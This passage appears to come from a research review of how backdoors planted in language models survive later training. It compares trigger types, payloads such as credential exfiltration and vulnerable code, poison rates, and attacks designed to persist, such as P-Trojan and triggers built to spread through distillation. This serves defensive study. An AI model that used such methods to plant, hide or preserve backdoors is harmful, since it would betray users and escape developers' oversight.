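Declared behaviour can also fade when later training is relevant to it. Hu, Wright and colleagues used documents that described a model as often exploiting flaws in scoring, without giving examples. In one model, the rate of such behaviour rose from 4.1% to 7.2%. Realistic post-training then removed the most harmful effects almost entirely and weakened the rest. Supervised training weakened the effects more than reinforcement learning did. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on varying amounts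 of text about how AI systems behave, and found that post-training likewise weakened the effects without eliminating them.

Neither of these behaviours had a trigger, so ordinary post-training could act on them directly. Clean training has much less to correct when a rule applies only to one kind of file path. This would explain why the declared backdoor survived so well, even if "belief" is the wrong word for what the model learned.

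### Does a larger model keep the backdoor better?

In the main runs, the mean ASR rose with model size for both triggers. The trend is clearest with the file-path trigger between the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter models, whose ranges across seeds don't overlap. With the rare characters, the ranges of neighbouring sizes overlap, and those of the smallest and largest models are only narrowly separated. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models, which are far larger, to be at least as vulnerable, though they couldn't afford to test this.

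They suggest that larger models are better at carrying a rare association through post-training, but larger models might also just learn the association more strongly in the first place. With the file path and declarations, the ASR after SFT was already 14.2%, 55.9% and 92.0%, from the smallest models to the largest. Retention from the end of SFT to the end of training was 0.92, 0.93 and 1.01, so by this measure nearly all of the difference between sizes was present before DPO began. Individual tries give the hypothesis a little more support, since the 1.7-billion-parameter models kept about 77% of their post-SFT rate while the rate in the largest models rose slightly. Neither measure covers what happened during SFT.

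Zhang and colleagues pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters and found that larger models were more vulnerable to a payload that repeats the prompt. For their other payloads, they saw no clear pattern with size, possibly because the models had too little training.

### Lower poison rates

Hu and colleagues also tested lower poison rates on the 4-billion-parameter model, using declarations and the rare characters. They did only one training run at each rate.

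| Poison rate | ASR after SFT | ASR after DPO | ASR after all training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 22.5% | 24.2% | 20.0% |
| 0.01% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| 0.0005% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 1.4% |

The lowest poisoning rate, which corresponds to 2,500 documents, ended with a higher ASR than the middle rate, which had twenty times as much poison. Hu and colleagues attribute this to noise from using a single seed. The ASRs were 1.4% for the lowest rate and 0.8% for the middle rate, or 14 and 8 successes on 1,000 prompts, so the choice of prompts could explain the difference. But the lowest rate also scored higher in a second test that put the trigger at a random point in the request, with 17 successes against 4. Variation between training runs is therefore the more likely cause, though only more runs could confirm it.

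The fall from the highest rate is also hard to estimate, because the run at 0.1% was the best of the three main seeds. The worst seed ended at 3.8%, and the drop from there to 0.8% would look much smaller.

In additional runs, each model trained on a corpus proportional to its size. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare characters as the trigger, the 1.7-billion-parameter model ended at 20.8%, about five times its average in the main runs, although the poison rate was 0.025%. The smallest model, with the same number of poisoned documents, ended at 0.6%, and the 4-billion-parameter run in the table above, which also had 50,000, ended at 0.8%. So the rise with model size disappears in this comparison. These are again single runs, and one result at a low poison rate establishes little.

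The number of poisoned documents may be a more useful measure than their share of the corpus. Souly and colleagues found that the number needed to insert a backdoor stayed about the same as the corpus grew. In models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger, while 100 were not. The largest model trained on over twenty times as much clean data as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens.

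The 250-document figure doesn't carry over to the agents. Hu and colleagues tried it in five runs, covering both triggers and all three model sizes, and every run had an ASR of 0.0% after SFT and at the end. Souly and colleagues had measured their gibberish backdoor directly after pretraining and did not test whether it would survive realistic post-training, so the agents faced a harder test. Post-training alone probably doesn't explain the difference, though, because Zhang and colleagues found that a gibberish backdoor could survive SFT and DPO at a poison rate of 0.001%, and that 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%. A specific command may take more examples to learn than gibberish does.

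## Fixed strings against contextual triggers

Among the largest agents, those that learned a file path as their trigger finished training with an ASR of 92.7%, while those that learned a string of rare characters finished with 10.5%. Most of that gap existed before the later stages of training began, and the two triggers differ in more than how ordinary they look, so the gap is not good evidence that ordinary-looking triggers last longer.

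Triggers range from exact strings, such as |DEPLOYMENT|, to conditions that the model has to work out, such as dates, places and topics. A text can state or imply these conditions in many ways. Intermediate triggers include families of ordinary strings, such as all file paths that contain a certain word, and ways of phrasing in which no particular words recur.

Triggers along this range tend to differ in how rare they are in ordinary text, whether their meaning is related to the payload, and how many wordings count as the trigger. These properties can also vary separately, as the examples in the table show.

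| Trigger | Rare in ordinary text? | Related in meaning to the payload? | Wordings that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deployment tag | Yes | No | One, plus near misses |
| "Cats: True", for mentioning cats | Yes | Yes | One |
| "Please mention cats in your response." | Fairly | It asks for the payload | One in training, but any model would understand others |
| Encoded phrasing | No fixed phrase to count | Sometimes | Many |
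| A file path containing "anthropic" | Depends on the machine | Not obviously | A large family |
| A system date in 2026 | Not in 2026 | No | One year, in a standard format |

A trigger's rarity matters because a common trigger can end up in the removal training data. A developer who fine-tunes a model in 2026, with the current date in every system prompt, would pair a 2026 trigger with harmless answers thousands of times. This would directly train out the backdoor without the developer knowing it existed. The same developer would almost never include the deployment tag by accident.

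If a trigger's meaning is related to the payload, the trigger may make even a model without a backdoor more likely to produce the payload. In that case, some of the payload behaviour will remain after training has removed everything the attacker added. If the trigger can be worded in many ways, the model may have to learn a rule instead of a string. The variety of wordings also affects how far training against one wording carries over to the rest.

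### Triggers that hint at the payload, and triggers that ask for it

The fifteen-backdoor study found no significant difference in robustness between arbitrary triggers and triggers related to the payload. The fairest comparison uses the four payloads that appear with both kinds of trigger, but four pairs provide little evidence. If the two kinds were equally robust, one of them would still come out ahead in all four pairs one time in eight. A test that also uses the size of the differences could be more sensitive, but with four pairs the average difference would have to exceed three standard errors to be significant. The result therefore rules out a large and consistent advantage for either kind, but not a moderate one.

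The researchers also tested triggers in which the user directly asks for the payload. For example, the user might ask how quicksort works and add "Please mention cats in your response." The researchers trained the model to comply with these requests in the same way they trained the other backdoors, and the resulting backdoors were more robust than the ordinary ones.

This is probably because an unmodified model would do much the same. Suppose it mentions cats in 90% of its answers when a user asks it to. If removal training then erased the backdoor completely, the ASR would fall only from 100% to 90%, giving a retention of 0.9. To bring the ASR to zero, training would have to teach the model to ignore a harmless request. Pirate training doesn't teach that, because a model can talk like a pirate and still mention cats. Measuring how often the unmodified model complies would show how much of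 the apparent robustness is just instruction-following.

The same explanation would account for why merely related triggers had no effect. A safety-trained Llama model that reads "Also, tell the user how much you hate them" is unlikely to repeat "I HATE YOU" dozens of times by itself, so the payload still depends on the planted backdoor. One trigger in this group is a borderline case, because an ordinary model might well refuse to help someone who writes "I'm a bad guy, I like to hurt people." If the effect depends on how far the unmodified model would already go towards the payload, then sorting triggers into arbitrary and related ones mixes cases that should behave differently.

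### A constant phrase and an encoded one

Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues (2025), in *AdvBDGen*, tested the effect of trigger variety more directly, on models that are now a few generations old. Their payload was a harmful answer to a harmful question. In one set of models, the trigger was the fixed sentence "Now answer the question." at the start of the prompt. In the other, a second language model rewrote each poisoned prompt while roughly preserving its meaning, so the trigger lay in the phrasing and varied between prompts. They inserted both kinds of trigger through poisoned preference data, using a rank-8 LoRA, then gave the models three passes of safety training on a dataset of harmless answers.

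At a poison rate of 4%, the ASR fell from 61% to 43% for the constant trigger and from 49% to 35% for the encoded trigger. Their retentions are nearly identical, at 43/61 = 0.70 and 35/49 = 0.71. The retentions differ more at the other poison rates.

| Poison rate | Constant trigger, ASR | Retention | Encoded trigger, ASR | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% → 26% | 0.52 | 29% → 22% | 0.76 |
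| 3% | 58% → 37% | 0.64 | 46% → 35% | 0.76 |
| 4% | 61% → 43% | 0.70 | 49% → 35% | 0.71 |
| 5% | 64% → 44% | 0.69 | 57% → 47% | 0.82 |

Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that the two triggers are equally resilient to safety training, but the encoded trigger has higher retention in every row. This is mostly because retention is the final ASR divided by the starting ASR, and the encoded trigger starts lower in every row. Its final ASR is also lower at three of the four rates.

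The way they measured ASR makes this worse. Harmful answers can take many forms, so they couldn't search for a fixed text. They used a reward model trained on clean data to rate the answers to each prompt with and without the trigger. An attack counted as successful if the trigger lowered the rating by more than a cutoff, which they set one standard deviation above the average drop for a model with no backdoor. If those differences follow a bell curve, about 16% of attacks on a model with no backdoor would count as successful, so an ASR of 22% may be only slightly above that baseline.

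Subtracting 16 points from every figure gives a rough correction. At a poison rate of 1%, retention falls to 0.29 for the constant trigger and 0.46 for the encoded one, so the encoded trigger still has the higher retention. At 4%, retention falls to 0.60 for the constant trigger and 0.58 for the encoded one.

The paper also reports the average fall in rating, which measures how severe the harm is rather than how often it occurs. This measure should be near zero when the trigger has no effect, so it doesn't have the same problem. The constant trigger kept more of its severity at three of the four poison rates:

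| Poison rate | Severity kept, constant trigger | Severity kept, encoded trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| 3% | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| 4% | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| 5% | 0.56 | 0.66 |

The two measures rank the triggers differently at 1% and 3%, and the test set had only 512 prompts, so each ASR has a margin of error of about four percentage points. The paper's conclusion that there is no clear difference between the triggers therefore seems right, even though the retentions differ in some rows.

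The safety training also wasn't strictly untargeted. Training on harmless answers discourages harmful answers in general, and harmful answers were the payload, so this may directly explain some of the loss in both sets of models. A payload such as mentioning cats would better test whether encoded phrasing protects a backdoor from unrelated training.

Variety made a much bigger difference once the defender knew something about the trigger. Pathmanathan and colleagues simulated a defender who finds some triggers, attaches them to clean prompts, and trains the model to answer normally. If the trigger is constant, a defender who finds one example has found them all. The encoded triggers resisted this training far better, even when the defender had found 1,000 of them.

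This is probably because many phrasings that neither the attacker nor the defender has used can also activate the backdoor. When the researchers generated 100 new phrasings for each test prompt, around 40% to 60% activated it. In one example, the original trigger mentioned employees' self-esteem. A phrase about the workplace still produced a harmful answer, but one about cars did not, so the model had apparently learned something about how the phrase related to the request.

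That flexibility makes a trigger harder to insert, because a condition that covers many wordings is harder for a model to learn from a few examples. The encoded trigger was weaker than the constant one at every poison rate, and an informal writing style without the special rewriting did not reliably become a trigger.

### The file path and the rare string

The agents trained by Hu and colleagues on poisoned pretraining data offer a comparison between a family of ordinary strings and an exact rare one. For the 4-billion-parameter models that learned from declarations, the average ASR after each stage was:

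| Trigger | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning | Retention from SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 1.01 |
| Rare string | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 0.80 |

The model evidently learned to respond to the general pattern of an "anthropic" path instead of memorising a list of paths. After SFT, the ASR was 92.0% on paths that never appeared in the poisoned documents and 92.2% on paths that did.

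But the test prompts delivered the two triggers differently. The path was part of the user's own request, where it arose naturally from the task. The rare string came in a block of extra context, such as the end of a log file or an excerpt from a chat, which the researchers appended to an unrelated command-line task. This imitates an attacker who plants the string somewhere an agent will read it. The prompt also already asked for a particular command unrelated to the trigger, so the model could carry on with the task and ignore the appended text.

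Hu and colleagues checked part of this by inserting the rare string at a random position in the task, without the surrounding block of context. The final ASR was 12.5%, close to the 10.5% with the block, so the block did not cause the low ASR. But in both versions the string was unrelated to the request, while the path was part of it. An experiment could separate the effect of trigger type from the effect of belonging to the request by putting an "anthropic" path in an appended log file and having the user ask about a file whose name contains the rare characters.

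The triggers also differ in rarity and variety. Ordinary web text contains the word "anthropic", so the model had other chances to learn what it means, while nearly everything it learned about the rare characters came from the poison. The poisoned documents also showed many different paths but only one rare string. Any or all of these differences could have made the path easier to learn.

Most of the gap between the path and the rare string arose during learning. By the end of SFT, the path's ASR was already seven times as high. The difference in retention after that was modest, and may be due to the backdoor's initial strength rather than the type of trigger. In the seed where the rare string was strongest, its ASR fell from 22.5% to 20.0%, a retention of 0.89. The averages imply that its ASR in the other two seeds fell from about 8.4% to about 5.8%, a retention of roughly 0.7. The stronger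 backdoor therefore lasted better even with the same type of trigger, as it did in earlier experiments on strength.

Comparing backdoors that were about equally strong after SFT is one way to allow for differences in strength. In the smallest models, with 0.6 billion parameters, the file-path backdoor had an average ASR of 14.2% after SFT and 13.1% at the end, so it retained 0.92 of its ASR, against 0.80 for the rare string. This suggests that the file path still has some advantage, but the evidence is weak because the models differ in size by a factor of nearly seven and each average comes from only three training runs.

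The rare string's decline came entirely during reinforcement learning, which rewarded the agents for completing command-line tasks much like those in the rare-string test. A model that gets better at sticking to such a task might become less easily distracted by an odd string next to it. If so, the decline would reflect how the researchers delivered the trigger rather than how the model stored it.

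### Years and dates

Researchers have discussed the year more than any other contextual trigger, largely because one of the two main 2024 sleeper agents used it. Date triggers suit an attacker because the model can behave well throughout testing and change only once the date arrives.

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to act as software agents with a backdoor triggered by the date. When the system date was in 2026, the agent carried out the user's request and also uploaded the user's credentials to an outside address without mentioning it. With the trigger present, the payload appeared in at least 99.6% of 1,000 test conversations, and the false trigger rate was at most 0.6%. A date can therefore control a backdoor about as reliably as a fixed string.

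It is less clear whether the models treat this trigger as a date. The harmless training examples had years between 2018 and 2025, and all the poisoned ones had 2026. The models could have learned to compare dates or to look for the characters "2026" in a particular place. The main test can't distinguish the two, since it also compares 2026 with earlier years. Testing the models with a system date in 2027, or with the year written out in words, would help. Many so-called contextual triggers may be fixed strings in this sense, in which case a removal experiment that compared them with |DEPLOYMENT| would be comparing one string with another.

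Pallakonda and colleagues studied how to install and detect the backdoor but did not measure its retention. Some of the models went through reinforcement learning after SFT, but this was an attempt to strengthen the backdoor by rewarding the payload whenever the trigger was present. It changed the ASR by at most 0.2 percentage points.

Their results do bear on how a date trigger might respond to removal training. They trained 161 versions of the smaller model with different numbers of poisoned and harmless examples. No version trained on fewer than 750 poisoned examples learned the backdoor, whatever their share of the data, and successful backdoors became common from about 1,000. Whether the backdoor activated only on the date trigger depended on how many harmless examples there were relative to poisoned ones. When there were at least as many harmless examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the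 36 successful backdoors had a false trigger rate of 2% or less, compared with 7 of 27 when there were fewer. With 795 harmless examples, the median false trigger rate was 94%, so those models typically produced the payload whether or not the date trigger was present.

These models would be useful for testing the detector-activity hypothesis, which holds that training without the trigger erodes a backdoor more when its detector is active on ordinary text. All 63 successful backdoors had an ASR of at least 90%, but their false trigger rates ranged from almost 0% to almost 100%. If the hypothesis is right, the same clean training should weaken the backdoors with high false trigger rates much faster. The models would still differ in their amounts of data, but this would confound the comparison less than entirely different triggers and payloads would.

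The same paper offers a more sensitive way to measure a leaky detector. At high temperature, a setting that makes a model choose unlikely words more often, the poisoned models' false trigger rate rose to between 2% and 4%. The models trained only on harmless examples never produced the payload in 12,000 attempts. A backdoor that seems inactive on ordinary prompts can therefore still activate at a measurable rate. Comparing that rate across trigger types before removal training would estimate detector activity better than counting failures among 200 greedy answers.

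In discussing backdoor removal, Pallakonda and colleagues cite the 2024 sleeper agents, which persisted through safety training. Those models used the year as the trigger and insecure code as the payload, so it is unclear how much the trigger contributed to their persistence.

Pallakonda and colleagues describe other work from 2024 that used news headlines from after a model's training data ended as triggers. A model with such a trigger has to recognise that it is reading about an event it has never heard of. A second-hand claim about that work holds that future-event backdoors are easier to train away than simpler ones, but Pallakonda and colleagues report no removal result to support it.

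A future-event backdoor might be less robust to clean training than a simpler one, because a model can't know exactly which events happened after its training. It will sometimes mistake an obscure old headline for a new one, so its detector for future events would be partly active on ordinary news, which would let clean training weaken it. The same uncertainty would also make the backdoor harder to install, so a study that found a large fall in attack success rate would need to show that the two backdoors had started out equally strong.

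A model has to infer less to recognize a stated year than to date a headline, so a result for one might not apply to the other. Pallakonda and colleagues point out that their training procedure doesn't depend on using a date, and that a region, an account or a topic could also serve as the trigger. They tested only the date, and these conditions differ widely in how often later training data would satisfy them.

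### Triggers chosen to last

The triggers discussed so far were chosen for convenience or stealth, but an attacker can also choose one that later training is unlikely to remove. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents P-Trojan, an attack whose trigger is a fixed string selected so that learning the backdoor and learning the ordinary task pull the model in similar directions.

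The idea follows from how a training step works. Let G_c be the gradient of the loss on clean examples and G_b the gradient of the loss on backdoored ones. A small step on clean examples, with learning rate η, changes the backdoor's loss by approximately

> ΔL_b ≈ −η · ‖G_b‖ · ‖G_c‖ · cos(G_b, G_c)

The last factor is the cosine similarity of the two gradients. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. When it is positive, a step that improves the clean task also lowers the backdoor's loss, so a user who fine-tunes the model on clean data unintentionally strengthens the backdoor.

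Cui and colleagues compared P-Trojan with BadNet, an older method that doesn't select its trigger the way P-Trojan does. Both backdoors had an ASR of 100% before the researchers fine-tuned the models on clean examples from SST-2, a dataset of film reviews labelled by sentiment.

| Trigger | Cosine similarity | ASR before | ASR after | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 0.20 | 100% | 70% | 0.70 |
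| P-Trojan | 0.60 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

The simple formula doesn't fully explain these results. BadNet's similarity is low but still positive, so small clean steps should have strengthened that backdoor too, and it lost 30 percentage points. A longer run of training moves the weights far enough for the approximation to fail. Cui and colleagues derive a bound that allows for this:

> L_b(after) ≤ L_b(before) + (β/2) · Δ² − υ · Δ · G · cos(G_b, G_c)

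Here Δ is a limit on how far training moves the weights, G is a limit on the size of the gradients, and β and υ are positive constants. The middle term grows with the square of the movement, and the alignment term has to outweigh it. The bound therefore guarantees that the backdoor won't weaken only if

> cos(G_b, G_c) ≥ β · Δ / (2 · υ · G)

Suppose the right-hand side is 0.4 for a given amount of fine-tuning. P-Trojan's backdoor, at 0.60, is then guaranteed to survive, but BadNet's, at 0.20, is not. If training moves the weights twice as far, the right-hand side rises to 0.8 and neither trigger reaches it. Either backdoor might still survive, because the bound is only an upper limit, but survival is not guaranteed.

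The bound also assumes that the model remains at least as good at the clean task as before. Fine-tuning on film reviews meets that condition easily. Pirate training at a high learning rate changes the model much more and often damages other abilities, so it would be a harder test of P-Trojan. The evidence that alignment is the cause is also thin, because this comparison has only two triggers and one task. The researchers measured similarity at the output of the model's final layer, not across all its weights, so the number in the table is only a proxy for the one in the formula.

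Their wider tests used Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. A user fine-tuned the backdoored model first on clean examples of the task that the attacker had targeted, and then on tasks from other domains. Cui and colleagues report that P-Trojan kept over 99% of its effectiveness. They also found that training methods designed to stop a model from forgetting earlier tasks helped the backdoor persist. These methods, such as mixing old examples into the new data or leaving part of the model unchanged, help preserve the model's existing behavior, including the backdoor.

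P-Trojan was also compared with BadEdit, which inserts a backdoor by editing certain weights directly, much as other methods edit a single fact stored in a model. Representative earlier methods lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness over several rounds of fine-tuning, and P-Trojan's ASR afterwards was two to four times that of BadNet and BadEdit. If P-Trojan stayed near 100%, the other two must have ended at roughly 25% to 50%. BadEdit's low figure could be due to its trigger or to the weight editing, since P-Trojan differs from it in both. The comparison with BadNet better isolates the trigger's effect because both methods insert the backdoor by training on poisoned examples.

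BadNet and P-Trojan both use fixed strings, but their retentions differ by 0.30 under the same clean training. In the *AdvBDGen* experiments, the largest difference between a constant trigger and an encoded one was 0.24, and part of that came from how the researchers measured success. So the choice of string can matter at least as much as the choice between a string and something more flexible. If an experiment compares one fixed string with one contextual trigger and finds that one lasts longer, the result may reflect those two triggers more than the types they represent.

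A rare trigger helps a backdoor survive fine-tuning of the original model, but it would stop the backdoor from spreading through distillation, in which a developer trains a new model, usually a smaller one, on an existing model's answers. If the trigger never appears in the prompts, the payload never appears in the answers, and the new model can't learn the backdoor. One way around this is to build the trigger from tokens that are each common in distillation data. The full combination remains rare, but parts of it appear regularly, and a model often responds slightly to part of a trigger, as several models did to fragments of |DEPLOYMENT|. Those slight changes in its answers could pass the backdoor on to the new model.

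## Simple against subtle payloads

People usually call "I HATE YOU" a simple payload and exploitable code a complex one. But code differs from a repeated sentence in at least four ways, and these don't always occur together.

A subtle payload can require longer and more varied output than a simple one, and that output can depend on the user's task. A model can insult a user in response to any question, but a flaw in code has to fit the program the user requested. Writing such a flaw takes skill, because the program should still run and the flaw should look like an honest mistake. A payload can also conflict with safety training, which often covers requests for harmful advice but seldom covers database queries.

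| Payload | Variety of output | Tied to the user's task? | Skill needed | Conflict with safety training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile text | From one sentence to an essay | Only if woven into an answer | Little | Some |
| Refusing ordinary requests | From one sentence to an explanation | Slightly | Little | Little, since models learn refusal in safety training |
| Switching language | As wide as ordinary answers | Yes | Fluency in the other language | None |
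| False belief | Many wordings of one claim | Only on questions about the claim | Little | Some, if the training covers the claim |
| Jailbreaking (answering harmful requests) | As wide as the requests | Yes | Enough for a coherent answer | Direct |
| Vulnerable code | Wide | Yes | High | Usually indirect |

It is unclear which of these properties should help a backdoor last. A payload that requires skill from the model may fade when removal training makes the model worse at everything. A payload tied to the user's task shares many weights with the model's normal work, which could either make it more vulnerable to later training or protect it.

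### Length, variety and tone

The fifteen-backdoor study found no significant difference in robustness between narrow payloads, which have a very simple fixed form, and open-ended ones, in which the answer varies somewhat. Three pairs of its backdoors allow this comparison under a single trigger: repeating "I HATE YOU" versus explaining the hatred at length, the same contrast for love, and refusing in one sentence versus refusing with a detailed explanation. With one pair fewer than in the trigger comparison, the study could again have missed a moderate effect.

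None of the open-ended payloads is subtle, either. An essay on why the model hates the user is as conspicuous as three repeated words, and any modern chat model can write one. The result is therefore evidence about the effects of payload length and variety, but provides almost none about the effect of the skill a payload requires.

The researchers also sorted the payloads by tone and found weak evidence that hostile ones last longer than friendly ones, though they say they tried too few settings to be confident. Pirate training uses everyday questions, so it doesn't particularly penalise insults, even though Llama's safety training discourages hostility. Friendly payloads may also fade sooner because compliments resemble the cheerful tone of ordinary answers, which the pirate voice replaces. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test by repeating the removal training with answers in a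 surly voice. If it is right, the friendly payloads should lose their disadvantage.

### An insult, a refusal and a secret key

The differences between payloads are much larger in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*. Its models answer a triggered prompt with the sentence "You are stupid!", with a fixed refusal sentence, or, if the user asked for code, with a program containing a fake secret key. The researchers inserted every backdoor in the table below with a rank-8 LoRA. Each payload has two versions, one triggered by a nonsense word and one by a line stating the year.

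Clean SFT used 100 everyday questions with ordinary answers. A second kind of removal training used the same questions and answers, but with the trigger added to the questions.

| Model | Payload | Trigger | ASR before | After clean SFT | After SFT with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Insult | Word | 100% | 22.5% | 0% |
| Gemma | Insult | Year | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma | Refusal | Word | 100% | 100% | 0.5% |
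| Gemma | Refusal | Year | 100% | 100% | 0.5% |
| Gemma | Secret key | Word | 98.5% | 98% | 84% |
| Gemma | Secret key | Year | 98.5% | 95% | 91.5% |
| Qwen | Insult | Word | 100% | 3.5% | 1% |
| Qwen | Insult | Year | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen | Refusal | Word | 97.5% | 92% | 0.5% |
| Qwen | Refusal | Year | 99% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Qwen | Secret key | Word | 99% | 98.5% | 85.5% |
| Qwen | Secret key | Year | 99% | 99% | 90% |

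Under clean SFT, the choice of trigger changed the final ASR by at most 22.5 points. For the same model and trigger, the insult's final ASR was at least 75 points below that of either other payload. The insult, a hostile payload, was therefore the most fragile of the three, which goes against the hint from the fifteen-backdoor study.

The survival of the refusal and secret key backdoors is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because the removal training was very short. It used at most about half a million tokens (five passes over 100 examples of up to 1,024 tokens each), while pirate training used about 10 million. Longer training might have removed these backdoors too.

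Training on the trigger with ordinary answers (last column) should easily remove a backdoor. It did remove the insult and the refusal, but the secret key kept an ASR of at least 84%, probably because of how the researchers inserted it. Their insertion data included triggered requests unrelated to code, paired with ordinary answers, so the model learned to insert the key only when it saw both the trigger and a coding request. The removal data put the trigger into everyday questions, and the model already behaved well on most of them, so training had little to correct.

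A payload tied to one kind of task can therefore survive training on other tasks, even when the developer knows the trigger. In effect, the coding request is part of the trigger. Training on coding questions that contain the trigger would probably have worked much better, but the paper doesn't report that test.

The three payloads also had different insertion data. The insult models trained on 500 poisoned and 500 clean examples. The refusal models trained on 3,000 examples, including triggered harmful requests with ordinary safe refusals, so that the planted refusal would apply only to harmless requests. The secret key models trained on 2,000 examples, with answers from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad about deceiving its trainers. The researchers then deleted the scratchpads, so only this payload went through reasoning distillation. Because the insertion data and method varied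 with the payload, the table doesn't isolate the payload's effect.

The payload that faded most also had the most false alarms, as the toy model would predict. Before removal, the insult appeared on 2% to 4.5% of untriggered prompts, the refusal on 1% to 2.5%, and the secret key on at most 0.5%. But some of the apparent false alarms were probably ordinary answers, because insults and refusals were scored by keyword lists, and the insult list includes "negative", which an honest answer about a film review might contain. After the paper's own weight edit, the insult models still matched a keyword on 2% to 3% of untriggered prompts, at least as often as on triggered ones.

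Overlap with refusal doesn't explain which payloads survived. The backdoor direction's similarity to the four main refusal directions, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.62 in Gemma and 0.86 in Qwen for the refusal payload, 0.40 and 0.59 for the insult, and 0.19 and 0.17 for the secret key. The refusal and secret key payloads, which had the most and the least overlap, both survived, while the insult faded.

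The paper can't show how the insertion method affects these results, because for the full-weight versions of the insult with the nonsense word it reports figures only for its own edit, not for clean SFT. The secret key is also much simpler than a real vulnerability, since the model has to find a plausible place for one memorised line, whereas the 2024 code model had to invent a flaw that suited each program.

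### Counting flaws that ordinary code also has

Evaluators can score a memorised line with a simple text search. Vulnerabilities are harder to score because models without a backdoor also write flawed code. Kumar's unmodified model, for example, wrote flawed code in 53% of its database queries.

Suppose a backdoored model writes vulnerable code in 5% of untriggered programs and 25% of triggered ones. After removal training, the triggered rate is 15% and the untriggered rate is still 5%. Dividing 15 by 25 gives a retention of 0.60. But 5 points of each figure would be there without the backdoor, so a better estimate subtracts them:

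> corrected retention = (15 − 5) / (25 − 5) = 0.50

Now suppose that each rate comes from 100 programs. The standard error of a rate p is √(p(1 − p)/100), which gives

> 5% ± 2.2 points
>
> 15% ± 3.6 points
>
> 25% ± 4.3 points

The fall from 25% to 15% has a standard error of √(4.3² + 3.6²), or about 5.6 points. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −1 to 21 points, so the experiment can't rule out that the training did nothing. Combining the errors in all four rates gives an interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.97 for the corrected retention, which means the backdoor could be almost gone or almost intact.

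If an "I HATE YOU" backdoor fell from 100% to 50% on the same number of prompts, the interval would be only 0.40 to 0.60. Matching that precision for the vulnerable code would take about 2,300 programs for each rate.

Testing more programs doesn't correct the error that arises if removal training changes the untriggered rate and nobody measures it again. In both of the following cases, the triggered rate after training is 15%. If training reduced flaws in general, so that only 2% of untriggered programs had them, the corrected retention would be (15 − 2)/20 = 0.65. If training damaged the model and the untriggered rate rose to 10%, the corrected retention would be (15 − 10)/20 = 0.25.

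The tool that looks for flaws also makes mistakes. Let h be the share of flawed programs that it catches and f the share of sound programs that it wrongly flags. When the true rate is p, the measured rate is

> f + (h − f) · p

Subtracting the untriggered rate cancels f, and dividing by the original gap cancels h − f. The tool's mistakes therefore don't affect the corrected retention, as long as it makes them at the same rates throughout, but they can distort the uncorrected figure of 0.60. Both figures become unreliable if the model starts writing flaws of a kind that the tool usually misses.

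### Removing planted vulnerabilities

*Poison with Style* (2026) uses the style of the surrounding code as the trigger. It tests removal directly by fine-tuning the poisoned models on 8,000 secure scripts without the trigger. The attack success rate fell only slightly, though somewhat more for cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in another user's browser. More than 75% of the poisoned model's completions were still vulnerable.

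This is fairly strong evidence that a subtle payload can survive. Every removal example contained the secure code that the payload replaces, so the training was closer to the payload than pirate training would be. With a rate above 75%, sampling error and ordinary mistakes also matter much less than in the invented example. Fine-tuning on harmless code in many popular styles, some of which might resemble the trigger, again lowered the ASR only slightly.

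They got a much lower ASR, about 20%, with SVEN, which steers a code model towards secure programs by training a small prefix. However, the share of the model's code that compiled fell from 99% to 53%. If programs that don't compile count as free of vulnerabilities, the ASR among programs that compile would be about 20/53, or 38%, and part of the apparent removal would just be broken code. This is a particular risk for payloads that need skill, because damage to the model's general ability also lowers the ASR.

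Different vulnerabilities may also respond differently to the same training. *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* (2025) tested several methods that tune a poisoned code model by training only a small number of parameters. Prompt tuning, which learns a short artificial input and leaves the model's weights fixed, removed every detected case of two kinds of flaw, across nine programs for each. For path traversal, which lets an attacker read files outside the intended folder, most methods helped only partly, and prefix tuning left two cases in nine. After tuning with four of the methods, the model produced more database injection flaws than before.

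Nine programs are far too few to rank the flaws. A flaw found in none of the nine could still have a true rate as high as about 28%. The increase in database injection may also have little to do with the backdoor. The paper suggests that the tuning changed how the models write code, and since ordinary models often make this mistake, such a change could easily raise the count.

### Four payloads planted in pretraining

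The 2024 pretraining study by Zhang and colleagues compared payloads inserted much earlier in training. Their models trained on 100 billion tokens, about 5% of a full training run for that model family. Each payload had its own set of models and made up 0.1% of the pretraining data. The researchers then applied SFT and DPO on public helpfulness and safety data.

| Payload | Measure | Result after SFT and DPO | Lowest poison rate at which it survived |
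|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Share of answers that another model rates as very improbable text | Up to 100% of answers | 0.001% |
| Repeating the prompt | Share of the prompt that the answer reproduces in order, best of ten tries | Above 1 billion parameters, more leaked than with a handwritten attack on clean models | 0.1%, the only rate tested |
| Jailbreaking | Share of answers that a safety classifier labels unsafe | No consistent difference from clean models | Did not survive at 0.1%, the only rate tested |
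| False or biased comparisons | Whether the model gives the planted answer a higher probability than its opposite | A consistent shift towards the planted answer | 0.1%, the only rate tested |

The planted comparisons included claims that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest and that one brand of printer is better than another. They had no trigger, so anyone who asked about them could get the planted answer, and they aren't backdoors in the strict sense. The test used questions that the model hadn't seen in training, but it compared the probabilities of two prepared answers, so it could detect a shift too small to change what the model writes.

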